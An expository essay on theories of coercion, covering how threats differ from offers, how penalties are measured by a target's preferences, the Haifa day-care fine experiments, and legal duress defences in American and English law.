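Harry Frankfurt's 1973 essay on coercion challenges the premise that targets choose by their own preferences. He reserved the word "coercion" for threats that victims cannot help giving in to. Such a threat arouses so strong a desire to avoid the penalty that the victim complies whether or not he thinks it reasonable to do so. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), another handout from the same course, describes a man with a pathological terror of bees. Somebody threatens him with a sting unless he performs some action. He performs it even though he can see that the sting would be the lesser evil.

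Suppose he rates being left alone at 0, the sting at −5 and the action at −20. His critical risk is then 20/5, or 4. No probability is higher than 1, so by his own judgement he should refuse even if the sting is certain.

If a person's preferences are his considered judgements about what is better, this man is a counterexample to the claim about motivation. If they include every desire that moves him, his terror counts too, and he prefers the action to the sting. Either way, the fear that moves him is his own, and the same threat would not have moved someone who was calm about bees. But anyone measuring a threat by the target's own valuation has to choose between how bad he judges the penalty to be and how strongly he fears it.

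Frankfurt's standard does not count many ordinary robberies as coercion. A man who hands over his wallet because he sensibly prefers that to a beating has acted under duress, but Frankfurt thinks the decision is still his and he remains responsible for it. To be coerced, he would have to be driven by a motive he could not control and did not want to act on. According to the encyclopedia, few other philosophers require this much. Frankfurt did so because he wanted coercion to be something that relieves its victims of moral responsibility.

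He also held that something is not really a penalty if it is reasonable to be entirely indifferent to it. His example is a victim with magic seven-league boots, who can be miles away before the robber fires. Her indifference is reasonable because the robber can't hurt her. The robber can hurt the passer-by who doesn't mind dying. If her indifference is unreasonable, the bullet may still count as a penalty for her, but it cannot coerce her because it arouses no irresistible fear.

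### Power over people who do not mind

Other philosophers think that Nozick and his successors were wrong to define coercion by what goes on in the target's mind. J. R. Lucas, in *The Principles of Politics* (1966), asked how an authority can get its decisions carried out however stubborn people are. He took imprisonment as the central case, because it would stop people from obstructing a court's judgement even if nobody regarded it as a penalty.

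In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Scott Anderson (2010) argues that coercers create or exploit a large difference in power, which lets them stop other people from doing most of what they might otherwise do. Coercers can kill, injure, shackle or confine people, or cut them off from food, shelter and tools. Threats are a common way to use this power, but a coercer can also use it directly. Anderson gives the example of a law against murder. Perhaps everyone who obeys it would have done so anyway, and the punishment deters none of the others. The threat then changes nobody's behaviour, but Anderson still considers the law coercive.

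He would presumably say the same about the robber and the unafraid passer-by. On his account, a target can defeat an attempt at coercion by neutralising the coercer's power, for instance by defending herself or making a threat of her own, but not merely by shrugging off the threat. Not every threat that the target dreads is a central case, either. Anderson thinks that blackmail over a victim's own secret misdeeds is quite different from blackmail over her ancestry or sexuality in a society where exposure would endanger her, because the victim with secret misdeeds put herself in the blackmailer's power.

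This seriously challenges the claim about coercion, but not the claim about motivation. A jailer can keep an indifferent prisoner in her cell, but the lock is what Schelling calls brute force, and it won't get her to sign a confession. Anderson himself says that coercion works mainly by prevention, and that getting someone to perform a particular act usually depends on being able to block the alternatives. But blocking the alternatives gives a person no reason to act if she wants none of them.

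Lucas's account also depends partly on the target's wants. He defined force as doing something to a man that the man does not want and can't prevent, or as stopping him from doing something he wants to do. Under this definition, the state would not be using force if it locked up a hermit who would be delighted to spend his life in a cell. Anderson avoids this problem by emphasizing what people are *able* to do.

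Anderson's objection to Nozick is stronger as a point about explanation. In an earlier paper, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), he separates Nozick's conditions on the threatener from those on the target. The threatener has to make a threat, intend it to influence the target and believe that it will. A man with a real gun and a child with an obvious water pistol could both meet these conditions, so only the target's reaction distinguishes the two cases. Anderson thinks a good account should explain that reaction by the gunman's power. A threatener usually gains nothing by punishing refusal, as with Wedge and Alice. But if he is so much stronger than the target that punishing her would cost him almost nothing, she would be unwise to rely on his restraint. His power therefore helps to explain why *q* is high and *b* is low for most victims of armed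 robbery, but it isn't another way for the threat to influence them.

### Bluffs

A robber with a replica gun can't shoot his victim, but she will hand over her money if she thinks the gun is real. Nozick accepted that a successful bluff coerces its target, even though she was in fact free to refuse. Conversely, in Nozick's view, a man who doesn't know that the police will catch him if he robs a bank is not free to rob it, but nobody has coerced him.

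Real power is likewise useless to a threatener if the target doesn't believe in it. Anderson remarks that a target who has never come across the kind of power a coercer has may dismiss the threat, however terrified she ought to be. A target responds to the cost she expects, which may be very different from the cost she would actually suffer.

Anderson replies that bluffers are free riders. Victims believe the man with the replica gun because other men with guns have shot people who defied them. If bluffing became too common, people would stop believing such threats. Anderson seems right about why gunmen in general are credible, but in any one robbery the victim's belief has the same effect whether or not the gun is real.

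Targets can bluff too, by pretending not to care about the penalty, but they do so much less often than threateners. Anderson again attributes this to the difference in power. A robber can often walk away from a failed bluff, while the victim may die. Mass movements of non-violent resistance use a similar strategy when their members defy threats as if indifferent to the consequences. Anderson says the movements led by Gandhi and Martin Luther King show that this can make threats futile, but only if many people take part and accept great suffering first. The members of these movements did mind prison and beatings, but they refused to comply because they cared more about something else, or because they expected their defiance to change what the authorities would do later.

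### Evidence of what the target minds

A threatener cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the target is indifferent to the penalty, doubts that it will come, or dreads it but has a stronger reason to resist. The claim about motivation has a related problem. If our only evidence of what people mind is whether they give in, the claim is true by definition and cannot help us predict anything. We would conclude that the passer-by minded dying more than losing her purse if she handed it over, and the opposite if she kept it. We would also conclude that the man who is terrified of bees preferred what he did, simply because he did it.

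To give it content, we need evidence of the target's preferences from somewhere other than the response to the threat. The lottery procedure that gave the traveller's utilities would work in principle. Before Alice appears, we could offer the linear Bob a choice between $9,000 for certain and a gamble that leaves him with either $10,000 or nothing. If he is indifferent when the chance of $10,000 is 90%, his critical risk for her threat should be 10%. If he then refuses to pay although he thinks there is a 60% chance that she will press the button, either his preferences have changed or the threat has added something the gambles left out, such as resentment at being pushed around. People's spending on locks, insurance or bodyguards is rougher evidence of the same kind. All of this evidence assumes that preferences stay fairly stable between settings, but someone who can discuss death calmly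 may feel differently at gunpoint.

Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine rose. The proportional response was larger among younger drivers and those with older cars. If these drivers tend to have less money, a given fine is probably a greater loss to them by their own judgment, and we could have predicted this without watching them at junctions. But members of ethnic minorities in Israel responded least, so income alone may not explain the differences.

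Galle and Mungan (2020) note in *Predictable Punishments* that economic analyses treat the subjective cost of a penalty as critical to its effect, but that reliable information about this cost is scarce. Asking people is an imperfect solution because anyone who expects a penalty has a reason to misreport how much it would hurt.

### The day-care fine

Feinberg wrote that a threat "puts a price tag on noncompliance". On this view, the target's other reasons stay as they were, and the penalty only makes defiance worse for the target. However, the philosopher Mark Migotti (2024), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices, and that we can't treat the two as equivalent in practice merely because both attach costs to actions. The best-known evidence that people may confuse them comes from a group of Israeli day-care centres.

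Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only recorded late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The centres added it to the monthly bill, normally 1,400 shekels. The other four centres introduced no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres abolished the fine without explanation.

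The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either.

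One explanation is that the fine taught parents how lateness would be punished. Their contract did not cover lateness, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually expel the child of a parent who was late too often. From a small fine, they could infer that the owner was mild and that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after the centres abolished the fine.

The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. On this account, parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour they should not abuse. Once there was a fine, they saw her as providing a service at 10 shekels a time, and felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a third norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms to explain three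 facts is not ideal.

Invented numbers can illustrate both explanations. Suppose that being late is worth 12 shekels to a mother, but she would pay 15 to avoid the guilt, so she comes on time. The centre then introduces a fine of 10 shekels. If the fine adds to her guilt, being late would leave her 13 shekels worse off, and she has even more reason to be punctual. If the fine replaces her guilt, being late leaves her 2 shekels better off. If the centre then drops the fine and her guilt does not return, she gains the full 12. Or suppose that she feels no guilt but sees a 2% chance that one more delay will get her child expelled, which would be as bad as losing 1,000 shekels. That is an expected loss of 20 shekels, and she would be glad to exchange it for a fine of 10.

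The study counts against the unstated assumption that a threat only adds a cost. A threatener who knew exactly how much parents minded losing 10 shekels would still have predicted the wrong result. The study does not refute the claim about motivation, because under both explanations the mother acts on her own preferences and beliefs.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'*, doubted the data. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he complained that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres whose managers had agreed to let Rubinstein call them, and this time recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose again under the same fine, and rose further after the fine ended. It rose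 most among the families who had been late most often at the start. The second study answers part of Rubinstein's complaint, although the same researchers ran both studies.

In the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, by contrast, late pick-ups fell after the town began in January 2013 to fine parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report a fall from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude the child. The threat of exclusion would have kept parents from concluding that a fine was the worst that could happen, and the appeal to the staff's interests may have kept them from seeing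 the fine as a price. Because the town did all this at once, we can't tell which measures reduced lateness.

*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were paid in advance to do a task. Those who broke the contract kept the money but left their partner with extra work. Breach carried no payment in one group, a small payment to the partner in another, and a payment proportional to the extra work in the third. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the payments made selfish participants more likely to do the task and those who cared about others less likely. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, so that nobody could regard it as compensating the partner, the participants who cared about others complied more. This supports the idea that they had been treating the payment as a price.

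The label's effect is less predictable. In another experiment, *Fee vs Fine*, a monetary penalty led some people to stop taking money and had the opposite effect on others. More people stopped when the penalty was called a fee than when it was called a fine, which we would not expect if the word "fine" were enough to convey disapproval.

A penalty can also deter people through more than its material cost. John Stuart Mill thought that laws against unpopular opinions did harm mainly by reinforcing stigma, which could deprive people of their living and so be as bad as prison. He thought people who did not depend on the goodwill of others had much less to fear from the stigma, though the law could still fine or imprison them.

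## Worse than what? The baseline that separates threats from offers

A cost is always a difference between two situations. Nozick held that a threat coerces only if defying it would leave the target worse off, so applying his condition requires a baseline to compare defiance with. In the robbery, the baseline seems clear because people walking home normally keep both their purses and their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a pharmaceutical company could also say "Your money or your life", but it might be offering to save a patient.

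Threats and offers are both conditional proposals, in which the proposer will bring about some consequence if, and only if, the target does a certain thing. The encyclopedia distinguishes them by comparing the consequence the target likes less with a baseline, which is her situation apart from the proposal. The robber threatens the passer-by because being shot would leave her worse off than she would normally be on her way home. A salesman who provides holidays only to customers who pay is making an offer, because everyone else is left without a holiday, as they were before. Even an outrageous price doesn't turn the offer into a threat. Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that someone selling a copy of Mill's *On Liberty* can ask any price without making the buyer worse off than he already was.

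If the target is indifferent between the two consequences, the encyclopedia suggests treating the proposal as an offer too unattractive to tempt her. The robber would then have made a poor offer to the passer-by who does not mind dying, even if he meant it as a threat. In *Coercive Offers*, the philosopher Robert Stevens (1988) goes further and argues that if a woman wants to die, a man who says he will kill her if she does something has made her a welcome offer, even though he meant to threaten her. Alice's proposal about the button is likewise a welcome offer to the Bob who has vowed poverty.

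### What will happen and what should happen

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what we predict or what we think people ought to do. In his best-known example, an owner beats his slave every day for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave will do some disagreeable task. The proposal is an offer on a predictive baseline, since the slave would otherwise get his usual beating, but a threat on a moral baseline, since nobody should be beating him at all.

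Suppose the slave values a day without a beating at 0, the task at −3 and a beating at −10. His critical risk is 3/10, and if the beating is certain, the pressure on him by Feinberg's measure is 10 − 3, or 7. Neither calculation uses a baseline. We need one only to say whether the owner has threatened him or made him an offer. Compared with the usual beating, the proposal lets the slave gain 7. Compared with a life without beatings, he loses 3 if he does the task and 10 if he refuses.

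The two baselines also give different answers when a boatman finds a man drowning and will rescue him only in return for his fortune. If the boatman would ordinarily have let him drown, the predictive baseline makes his proposal an offer. *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers* (Lyons, 1975) reports Nozick as saying that readers who think people should rescue drowning men for nothing will judge the proposal a threat.

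In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), the philosopher David Zimmerman discusses another case from Lyons. A debtor has owed money for so long that his creditor no longer expects to be repaid. The debtor now says he will pay if the creditor does him an unpleasant favour. This is an offer when compared with what the creditor could expect, but he was entitled to the money without doing any favours.

The verdicts are reversed in Nozick's example of the drug dealer. The dealer usually sells an addict his dose for $20, but today he will supply it only if the addict beats somebody up. The addict could predict that he would get his dose for $20, so by that baseline the dealer is threatening to withhold it. But if the dealer ought not to supply drugs at all, withholding them leaves the addict no worse off than he should be, so by the moral baseline the dealer is making an offer.

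When the baselines conflict in this way, Nozick uses whichever one the target prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which nobody beats him, and the addict presumably prefers the predictive baseline, in which he gets his drugs. Both proposals therefore count as threats under this rule.

The table adds two cases in which the predictive and moral baselines agree. One is Feinberg's lecherous millionaire, who propositions a woman in desperate financial trouble. I assume that he did not cause her trouble and has no duty to relieve it. The other is an electricity company that will cut off a customer unless he pays his bill. In the last column, the baseline is whatever the target would like the proposer to do.

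| Proposal | Predictive baseline | Moral baseline | Nozick's rule | Target's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to slave | Offer | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Boatman to swimmer | Offer | Threat, if he should rescue for free | Threat | Threat |
| Debtor to creditor | Offer | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Dealer to addict | Threat | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Millionaire to woman | Offer | Offer | Offer | Threat |
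| Electricity company to customer | Offer | Offer | Offer | Threat |

The baseline a target prefers is usually the one that makes refusal worse by comparison, so under Nozick's rule a proposal tends to count as a threat if it would be one under either baseline. An addict who wished the dealer had never sold to him might be an exception. He would prefer the moral baseline, so the dealer's proposal would count as an offer, even though he still craved the drug as much as ever. Anyone who relies on the target's preferences would have to decide whether the wish or the craving counts as his preference.

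### Letting the target's wishes decide

Michael Gorr (1986), in *Toward A Theory of Coercion*, wanted an account of coercion that made no reference to right and wrong. He argued that if the target's preferences matter when the two baselines differ, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines coincide. He therefore let those preferences set the baseline in every case. This would suit someone who already measures the penalty by the target's preferences, since both the baseline and the penalty would then depend on them.

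But people can want almost anything from one another. Customers would like free electricity, and workers would like to be paid for doing nothing. If the baseline is what people would like, a company that cuts off customers who don't pay is going out of its way to harm them, and so is an employer who fires people who don't work. The encyclopedia objects that this account finds coercion in a vast range of ordinary dealings.

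Gorr tried to prevent this by restricting which preferences count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explains that they must concern what the proposer does, not what he fails to do. Otherwise a shopkeeper would be threatening his customers by not giving his goods away. The restriction should also turn the millionaire's proposal back into an offer, since he threatens only to keep his money. It doesn't so clearly help the electricity company, which has to act to disconnect a customer. If the meter stopped by itself when the customer's credit ran out, the company would presumably not be making a threat, but it is hard to believe that coercion depends on the type of meter.

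Gorr accepted one surprising result of his account. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith says he will stop for a fee, Smith's proposal is coercive. Most of us would want to know whether Smith likes television before calling his proposal coercive.

### Rights, and the coercion that respects them

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the most influential recent work on the subject, uses the moral baseline. His test requires that the proposer threaten to make the target worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and that the target have no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating could have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but she could still reasonably refuse to commit a murder.

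The case for using rights as the baseline is strongest where two proposals otherwise look alike. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, adapts two examples from Wertheimer. A private pharmacist asks $50, a reasonable price, for medicine that a customer urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the medicine for free, also asks for $50. Both customers have little choice but to pay. Only the second could justifiably demand his money back on the grounds that the pharmacist coerced him, and the obvious explanation is that he had a right to the medicine.

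We can't use the rights test to classify the boatman's proposal until we settle whether the swimmer has a right to an easy rescue. If he has none, then by this test the boatman can demand his entire fortune without threatening him. Stevens raises a different difficulty with two blackmailers, one who threatens to tell the press about an affair and another who threatens to tell the police about a crime. Suppose that telling the press would be wrong, while telling the police is a citizen's duty. By the moral baseline, the blackmailer who knows about the crime is offering her victim an undeserved favour for money. Stevens thinks we regard both proposals as threats, regardless of which secret the blackmailer ought to reveal.

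Justified coercion causes a similar problem. Garnett describes a man who often drives drunk until the government introduces a fair penalty, then stops only to avoid it. He has no right to escape that penalty, so by the rights test the government has not coerced him. Many people would say that it has, and that it was right to do so. Wertheimer's defenders can reply that they are interested only in coercion that wrongs its victim or invalidates his consent. Garnett accepts their account of that kind of coercion, but he thinks there is another kind, which is being forced to serve somebody else's will. It can make a person's life worse even when nobody has violated his rights.

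Zimmerman objected to the moral baseline for a different reason. Socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued about whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve, and both sides thought they were arguing about freedom. If we had to know whether capitalism was just before we could call a wage offer coercive, the charge of coercion would add nothing, because the two sides would already have settled their disagreement.

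He therefore kept the predictive baseline and conceded that the slave's owner makes an offer, though a coercive one. On his view, an offer is coercive if the proposer actively prevents the target from being in some feasible situation that she would much prefer. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach and offers him a terrible job so that he won't starve. A rival owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, gets there first and offers him an equally terrible job. Zimmerman thinks both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. Likewise, someone who corners the market in penicillin and sells it at an outrageous price coerces his customers, while someone whose stock happens to be the only one left merely exploits them.

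An editor of the journal sent Zimmerman a pair of cases to test whether his account could do without rights. In one, a man steals a car that a woman needs for her living, and offers to return it if she does him a favour. In the other, she had stolen the car from him years ago, and he takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases he removes her from a situation she prefers, so both offers seem coercive on Zimmerman's account. Zimmerman said he was not sure about the second case, and suggested that a good theory may have to override a few intuitions. According to the encyclopedia, the dispute may be partly verbal, because the kidnapping that stranded the man on the beach seems to have coerced him, whatever we call the job offer.

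Zimmerman also thought that motives could matter. One prosecutor charges a man with trafficking heroin because she has a strong case, and only then thinks of offering him a lesser charge in return for evidence. Another prosecutor has a weak case and brings the same charge to scare a defendant into pleading guilty to a lesser one. Zimmerman's intuition was that only the second prosecutor makes a coercive offer. Since both defendants face the same charge and may get the same deal, he looked for the difference in the prosecutors' reasons for bringing the charge.

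### Why the proposer chose the penalty

Grant Lamond (1996), in *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail*, argues that the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is that the threatener proposes to do something *because* the target does not want it done. This explains why threatening to do something legal can be blackmail. A newspaper may print a true story about an affair to attract readers, whereas a blackmailer proposes to reveal the affair because the victim would hate that. Lamond adds that the law rarely considers people's motives, which is why blackmail puzzles lawyers.

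The encyclopedia objects that a bluffer does not intend any harm, and that wanting to put someone at a disadvantage does not always need an excuse. For example, a host may seat a rival between two boring dinner guests without violating anyone's rights. These objections are more about whether threats are wrong than about which proposals are threats. Even a bluffer chooses which consequence to threaten because the target would dislike it.

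In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016) asks what would have happened otherwise, rather than what the motive was. He argues that a threat to do something lawful is unlawfully coercive only when it is "contrived", meaning that the threatener would not have done it if he had been unable to threaten it. By this test, Nozick's employer makes a contrived threat only if he would have kept the business open if he had been unable to threaten to close it.

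As a related test, some decision theorists ask whether the proposer would do the same thing if the target were indifferent to it. Suppose builders run a road through someone's house. If they chose the route because it is the shortest, they would have chosen it even if the owner didn't mind. If they chose it because he minds, and would otherwise have gone round the house, they are using his dislike of it against him.

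The indifference test can distinguish between two noisy neighbours who charge the same price for quiet. Suppose a woman would pay up to $50 for a quiet evening. One neighbour loves loud music and values playing it at $20. He will turn it down for $30, which leaves him $10 better off and her $20 better off. Another neighbour has no interest in music, but he has noticed that she hates it, and he plays it until she pays him $30 to stop. If she went deaf, the first neighbour would keep playing his music and the second would stop, so by this test only the second is threatening her.

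A predictive baseline could easily miss this. If the second neighbour has played his music every night for a month, she will expect it tonight too, and his proposal will look like an offer. The indifference test also shows that her willingness to pay gives him a reason to start, since he makes the noise only because she minds it and can pay. This is one reason decision theorists who recommend a policy of refusing threats want to distinguish threats from trade.

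Most people have mixed motives. Suppose a man would play his music at moderate volume for pleasure, but turns it up in the hope that his neighbour will pay him. He is threatening her only with the extra volume. He might also acquire a taste for loud music so that his threats would look like offers to trade. We could then ask whether he would have acquired the taste if she hadn't minded the noise, but he may have acquired it long ago, which would make this hard to find out.

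Lamond's test and the indifference test also treat the unafraid passer-by differently from the baseline accounts. The robber chose death as the penalty because he assumed she would mind it. If he had known she didn't, he would have had no reason to mention shooting her. So he did threaten her, although he chose the threat badly and the penalty would not make her worse off by her own valuation. To get this result, we have to apply the test to the robber's beliefs about her, because she is already indifferent to dying.

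The indifference test is broad enough to count some refusals in the ultimatum game as threats. One player proposes how to divide $100, and the other accepts the division or refuses it, in which case neither gets anything. Suppose the responder always accepts an even split but accepts an offer of $20 only 60% of the time. A proposer who offers $20 can then expect 0.6 × $80, or $48, which is less than the $50 he would get by offering an even split. The responder's policy gives him a reason to be fair, but only because he wants the money. If he didn't care about it, refusing would cost her $20 without influencing him, so she would have no reason to refuse, which makes her policy a threat by the indifference test.

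That sounds wrong to many people, who think of her as resisting unfair treatment. We could exclude her by counting only penalties that leave the target with less than his fair share, but then we would need to know what is fair, and so would be relying on the moral baseline again. A simpler answer is to agree that she makes a threat but add that it may be justified. Lamond thinks that threats need a justification but often have one. This answer also fits the drink-driving law. If the law's only purpose is to deter, the state would have no reason to fine drivers who didn't mind paying. The state therefore threatens drivers, whether or not the threat is fair.

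### When the parties dispute the default

Decision theorists sometimes model extortion as a small game. The extortionist can leave things as they are, which is the default, or make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists. If he resists, the extortionist carries out the threat or backs down. These are the outcomes when Alice demands $1,000 from Bob.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
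| Default: no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob surrenders | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob resists and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob resists and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Surrender has to be the best outcome for the extortionist, or she would gain nothing by making the threat. For the target, it must be worse than the default. Carrying out the threat has to be worse for the extortionist than either backing down or the default, so she would do it only for the sake of the threat. This is extortion rather than hard bargaining because carrying out the threat also leaves the target worse off than the default. Buyers and sellers often threaten to walk away, but if they do, everyone keeps what they had.

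The diagram is precise once we have the default, but it doesn't show how to find it. Suppose a machine nobody controls is about to destroy Bob's $10,000, and Alice will stop it for $1,000. Bob still has to choose between keeping $9,000 and losing everything, but losing everything is now the default, so Alice is offering him a rescue. If she started the machine herself yesterday, her proposal is still an offer if we take the default from this morning, but it is a threat if we take the default from before she started the machine.

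In one of Stevens's examples, a highwayman points a gun at a traveller and says "I am going to kill you". Some time later he says "Your money or your life". By then the traveller expects to die, so she is glad of the demand because it gives her another option. Stevens concludes that the demand is an offer, that it is as bad as an ordinary robbery, and that offers can therefore coerce. But we could equally conclude that Stevens has taken the baseline from the wrong moment. If we compare the traveller's position with her position before she met the highwayman, both of his remarks are part of one threat.

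The highwayman case at least has an obvious earlier moment to use as the baseline. In the Cuban missile crisis, each side had a different baseline. The Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, which the Soviets had violated. The Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, one could argue that the default was nuclear war, in which case almost no demand would count as extortion.

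In a pay dispute, the union may say the default is the company's long-standing practice of paying well, while the managers say the default is making a profit. Negotiators also try to move the default in their favour. For example, a general who says he would be happy to compromise but might not be able to control his army is presenting an attack as something that will happen by itself unless the other side helps him prevent it.

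Motives don't always settle these disputes. A photographer who follows an adulterous couple to sell them the pictures is a blackmailer. One who catches them by accident in the background of another shot, and charges them for not selling it, is harder to classify. Suppose that photographers who work near places where lovers meet earn more from such accidents, and that the rest change jobs because they can't make a living. Couples still have to pay the photographers who remain, even though none of them chose where to work in order to profit from these accidents.

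## Whose valuation counts in law: the actual person's or a standard person's

After judges find that someone made a threat, they must still decide whether it was serious enough to cancel a contract or excuse a crime. They can measure its seriousness by the target's own preferences and fears (a subjective standard) or by what a reasonable or typical person would feel in the target's place (an objective standard).

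Feinberg's *Harm to Self* contains two cases in which these standards conflict. In one, an extremely neurotic man cannot bear to be patted on the back. Someone larger and stronger who knows this threatens to pat him unless he signs over most of his property, and he signs in horror. The threat coerced him by the subjective standard, because he would rather lose his property than endure the pat, but not by the objective standard, because almost anyone else would have chosen the pat.

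In the other case, a street urchin threatens to shoot Mother Teresa in the head unless she hands over her money. She was about to give him all of it anyway, out of charity. By the objective standard, this is an ordinary robbery. By the subjective standard, she gave the money willingly, although she had no choice. Unlike the passer-by who doesn't mind dying, she may mind death very much, but she doesn't mind the demand. Her critical risk is therefore zero or less, and she would have handed over the money even if she had thought the gun was a toy. Feinberg says she acted *under* coercion but not *from* it.

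In both cases he uses the actual target's preferences to decide who keeps the property, and the standard person's to decide whether the threatener is a criminal. He thinks a court could sensibly acquit the back-patter of criminal extortion and still make him return the goods. If Mother Teresa testifies that she wanted the urchin to have her money, the urchin should be allowed to keep it as a gift but is still guilty of making an illegal threat. Threats of that kind usually lead to either the harm demanded or the greater harm threatened, so the state has reason to punish them even when one does no damage.

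The acquittal in the back-pat case is the least convincing of these verdicts. An objective standard protects people who could not have known that a harmless remark would terrify someone, but this defendant knew that a pat would terrify his target and chose it for that reason.

Feinberg defends the subjective standard on grounds of autonomy. Where only the target's own interests are at stake, he sees no reason to value her options except as she does, however eccentric or even perverse her valuation may be. Using a standard person's valuation would mean judging her by statistical averages. The subjective standard also stops people from using a threat as an excuse for doing what they already wanted to do. Feinberg imagines an employee who has been praying for a certain account when his boss tells him to take it or be fired. When the account later damages his career, the employee can't complain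 that his boss forced it on him.

Feinberg says that in the "Court of Heaven", where all the facts are known, judges would always measure willingness by the actual person's own valuation. Human judges rarely know how bad a particular person would consider a broken leg, so they presume the usual valuation. They will sometimes be wrong, and treat a target who did consent as if she had not. Feinberg thinks the threatener has no grounds for complaint, because he was prepared to go ahead whether she consented or not.

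Feinberg drops the subjective standard when giving in would harm other people. Suppose a man reacts to losing small sums as others react to torture. An enemy agent takes $100 from him and will return it only for military secrets. The man values his country's security as highly as anyone, but he can't bear to lose the money, so he talks. By his own preferences, the agent coerced him. Feinberg would convict him anyway, and admits that this amounts to punishing him for being the kind of person who has such preferences. The more harm the target does to others by giving in, the more courage Feinberg thinks a court may expect.

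### Duress as a defence to crime

A defendant who pleads duress admits the act but claims that somebody's threat made him do it. The defense appears in section 2.09 of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many American states have used as a template. As Leo Katz explains in his encyclopedia entry *Excuse*, the section excuses a defendant if someone used or threatened unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". The test therefore combines a standard person's firmness with the defendant's own situation.

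The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had to separate the actual person's valuation from a standard person's in the case of Richard DeMarco, who had lied to the police and at a hearing to support a false complaint by Frank Larwa, the man he lived with. There was evidence that Larwa had shot DeMarco with a BB gun, choked him, and threatened to kill him or take away his social security cheques. DeMarco had a metal plate in his head, seizures, and the intellectual level of a third-grade pupil. The trial judge would not let the jury consider duress, partly because he saw no immediate threat of death or serious injury.

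Nigro (2002) called the duress test a hybrid in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Richard DeMarco*, the opinion that gave DeMarco a new trial. Jurors should imagine a person of reasonable firmness who has the defendant's size, strength, age and health, but not his temperament, intelligence, courage or moral fortitude. They may also consider a "gross and verifiable" mental disability. A colleague who agreed with the result objected, in *Commonwealth v. DeMarco (Concurring Opinion)*, that this let the defendant's own mental firmness back into the test, and that experts would offer opinions about what he could have resisted.

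Prosecutors in England and Wales work with a narrower defence. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, the CPS's *Defences* (2018), sets out two questions from a leading case:

1. Did the defendant act because of what he reasonably believed the threatener had said or done, which gave him good cause to fear death or serious injury?
2. Would a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, have responded in the same way?

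Usually the only relevant characteristics are age and sex, though pregnancy, serious physical disability or a recognised mental illness may also count. A low IQ does not count, nor does being easily pressured, unless that pliability results from a mental illness, a mental impairment or a recognised psychiatric condition. Duress is no defence to murder, and the review of homicide law described in the Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) covers this rule.

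If the man who dreads a pat on the back robbed a shop to avoid one, his duress defence would fail the first question of the English test because nobody had threatened him with death or serious injury. It would also fail under the Model Penal Code, because a person of reasonable firmness could resist the threat.

Neither test is wholly objective, however. Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, points out that a defendant could meet all the listed elements of the American federal defence even if he had been eager to commit the crime anyway. The first English question excludes him, because the threat must be what made him act. A defendant therefore succeeds only if he gave in out of real fear and a standard person would probably have given in too.

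Judges and legislators have several reasons for this limit. The Model Penal Code's official commentary, quoted in *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), calls it hypocritical to hold a defendant to a standard that judges could not say they would meet themselves. The commentary on Hawaii's version, in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§702-231 Duress*, similarly says that the criminal law should not condemn what most people would do. These arguments support an excuse for ordinary weakness but not for giving in where most people would hold out.

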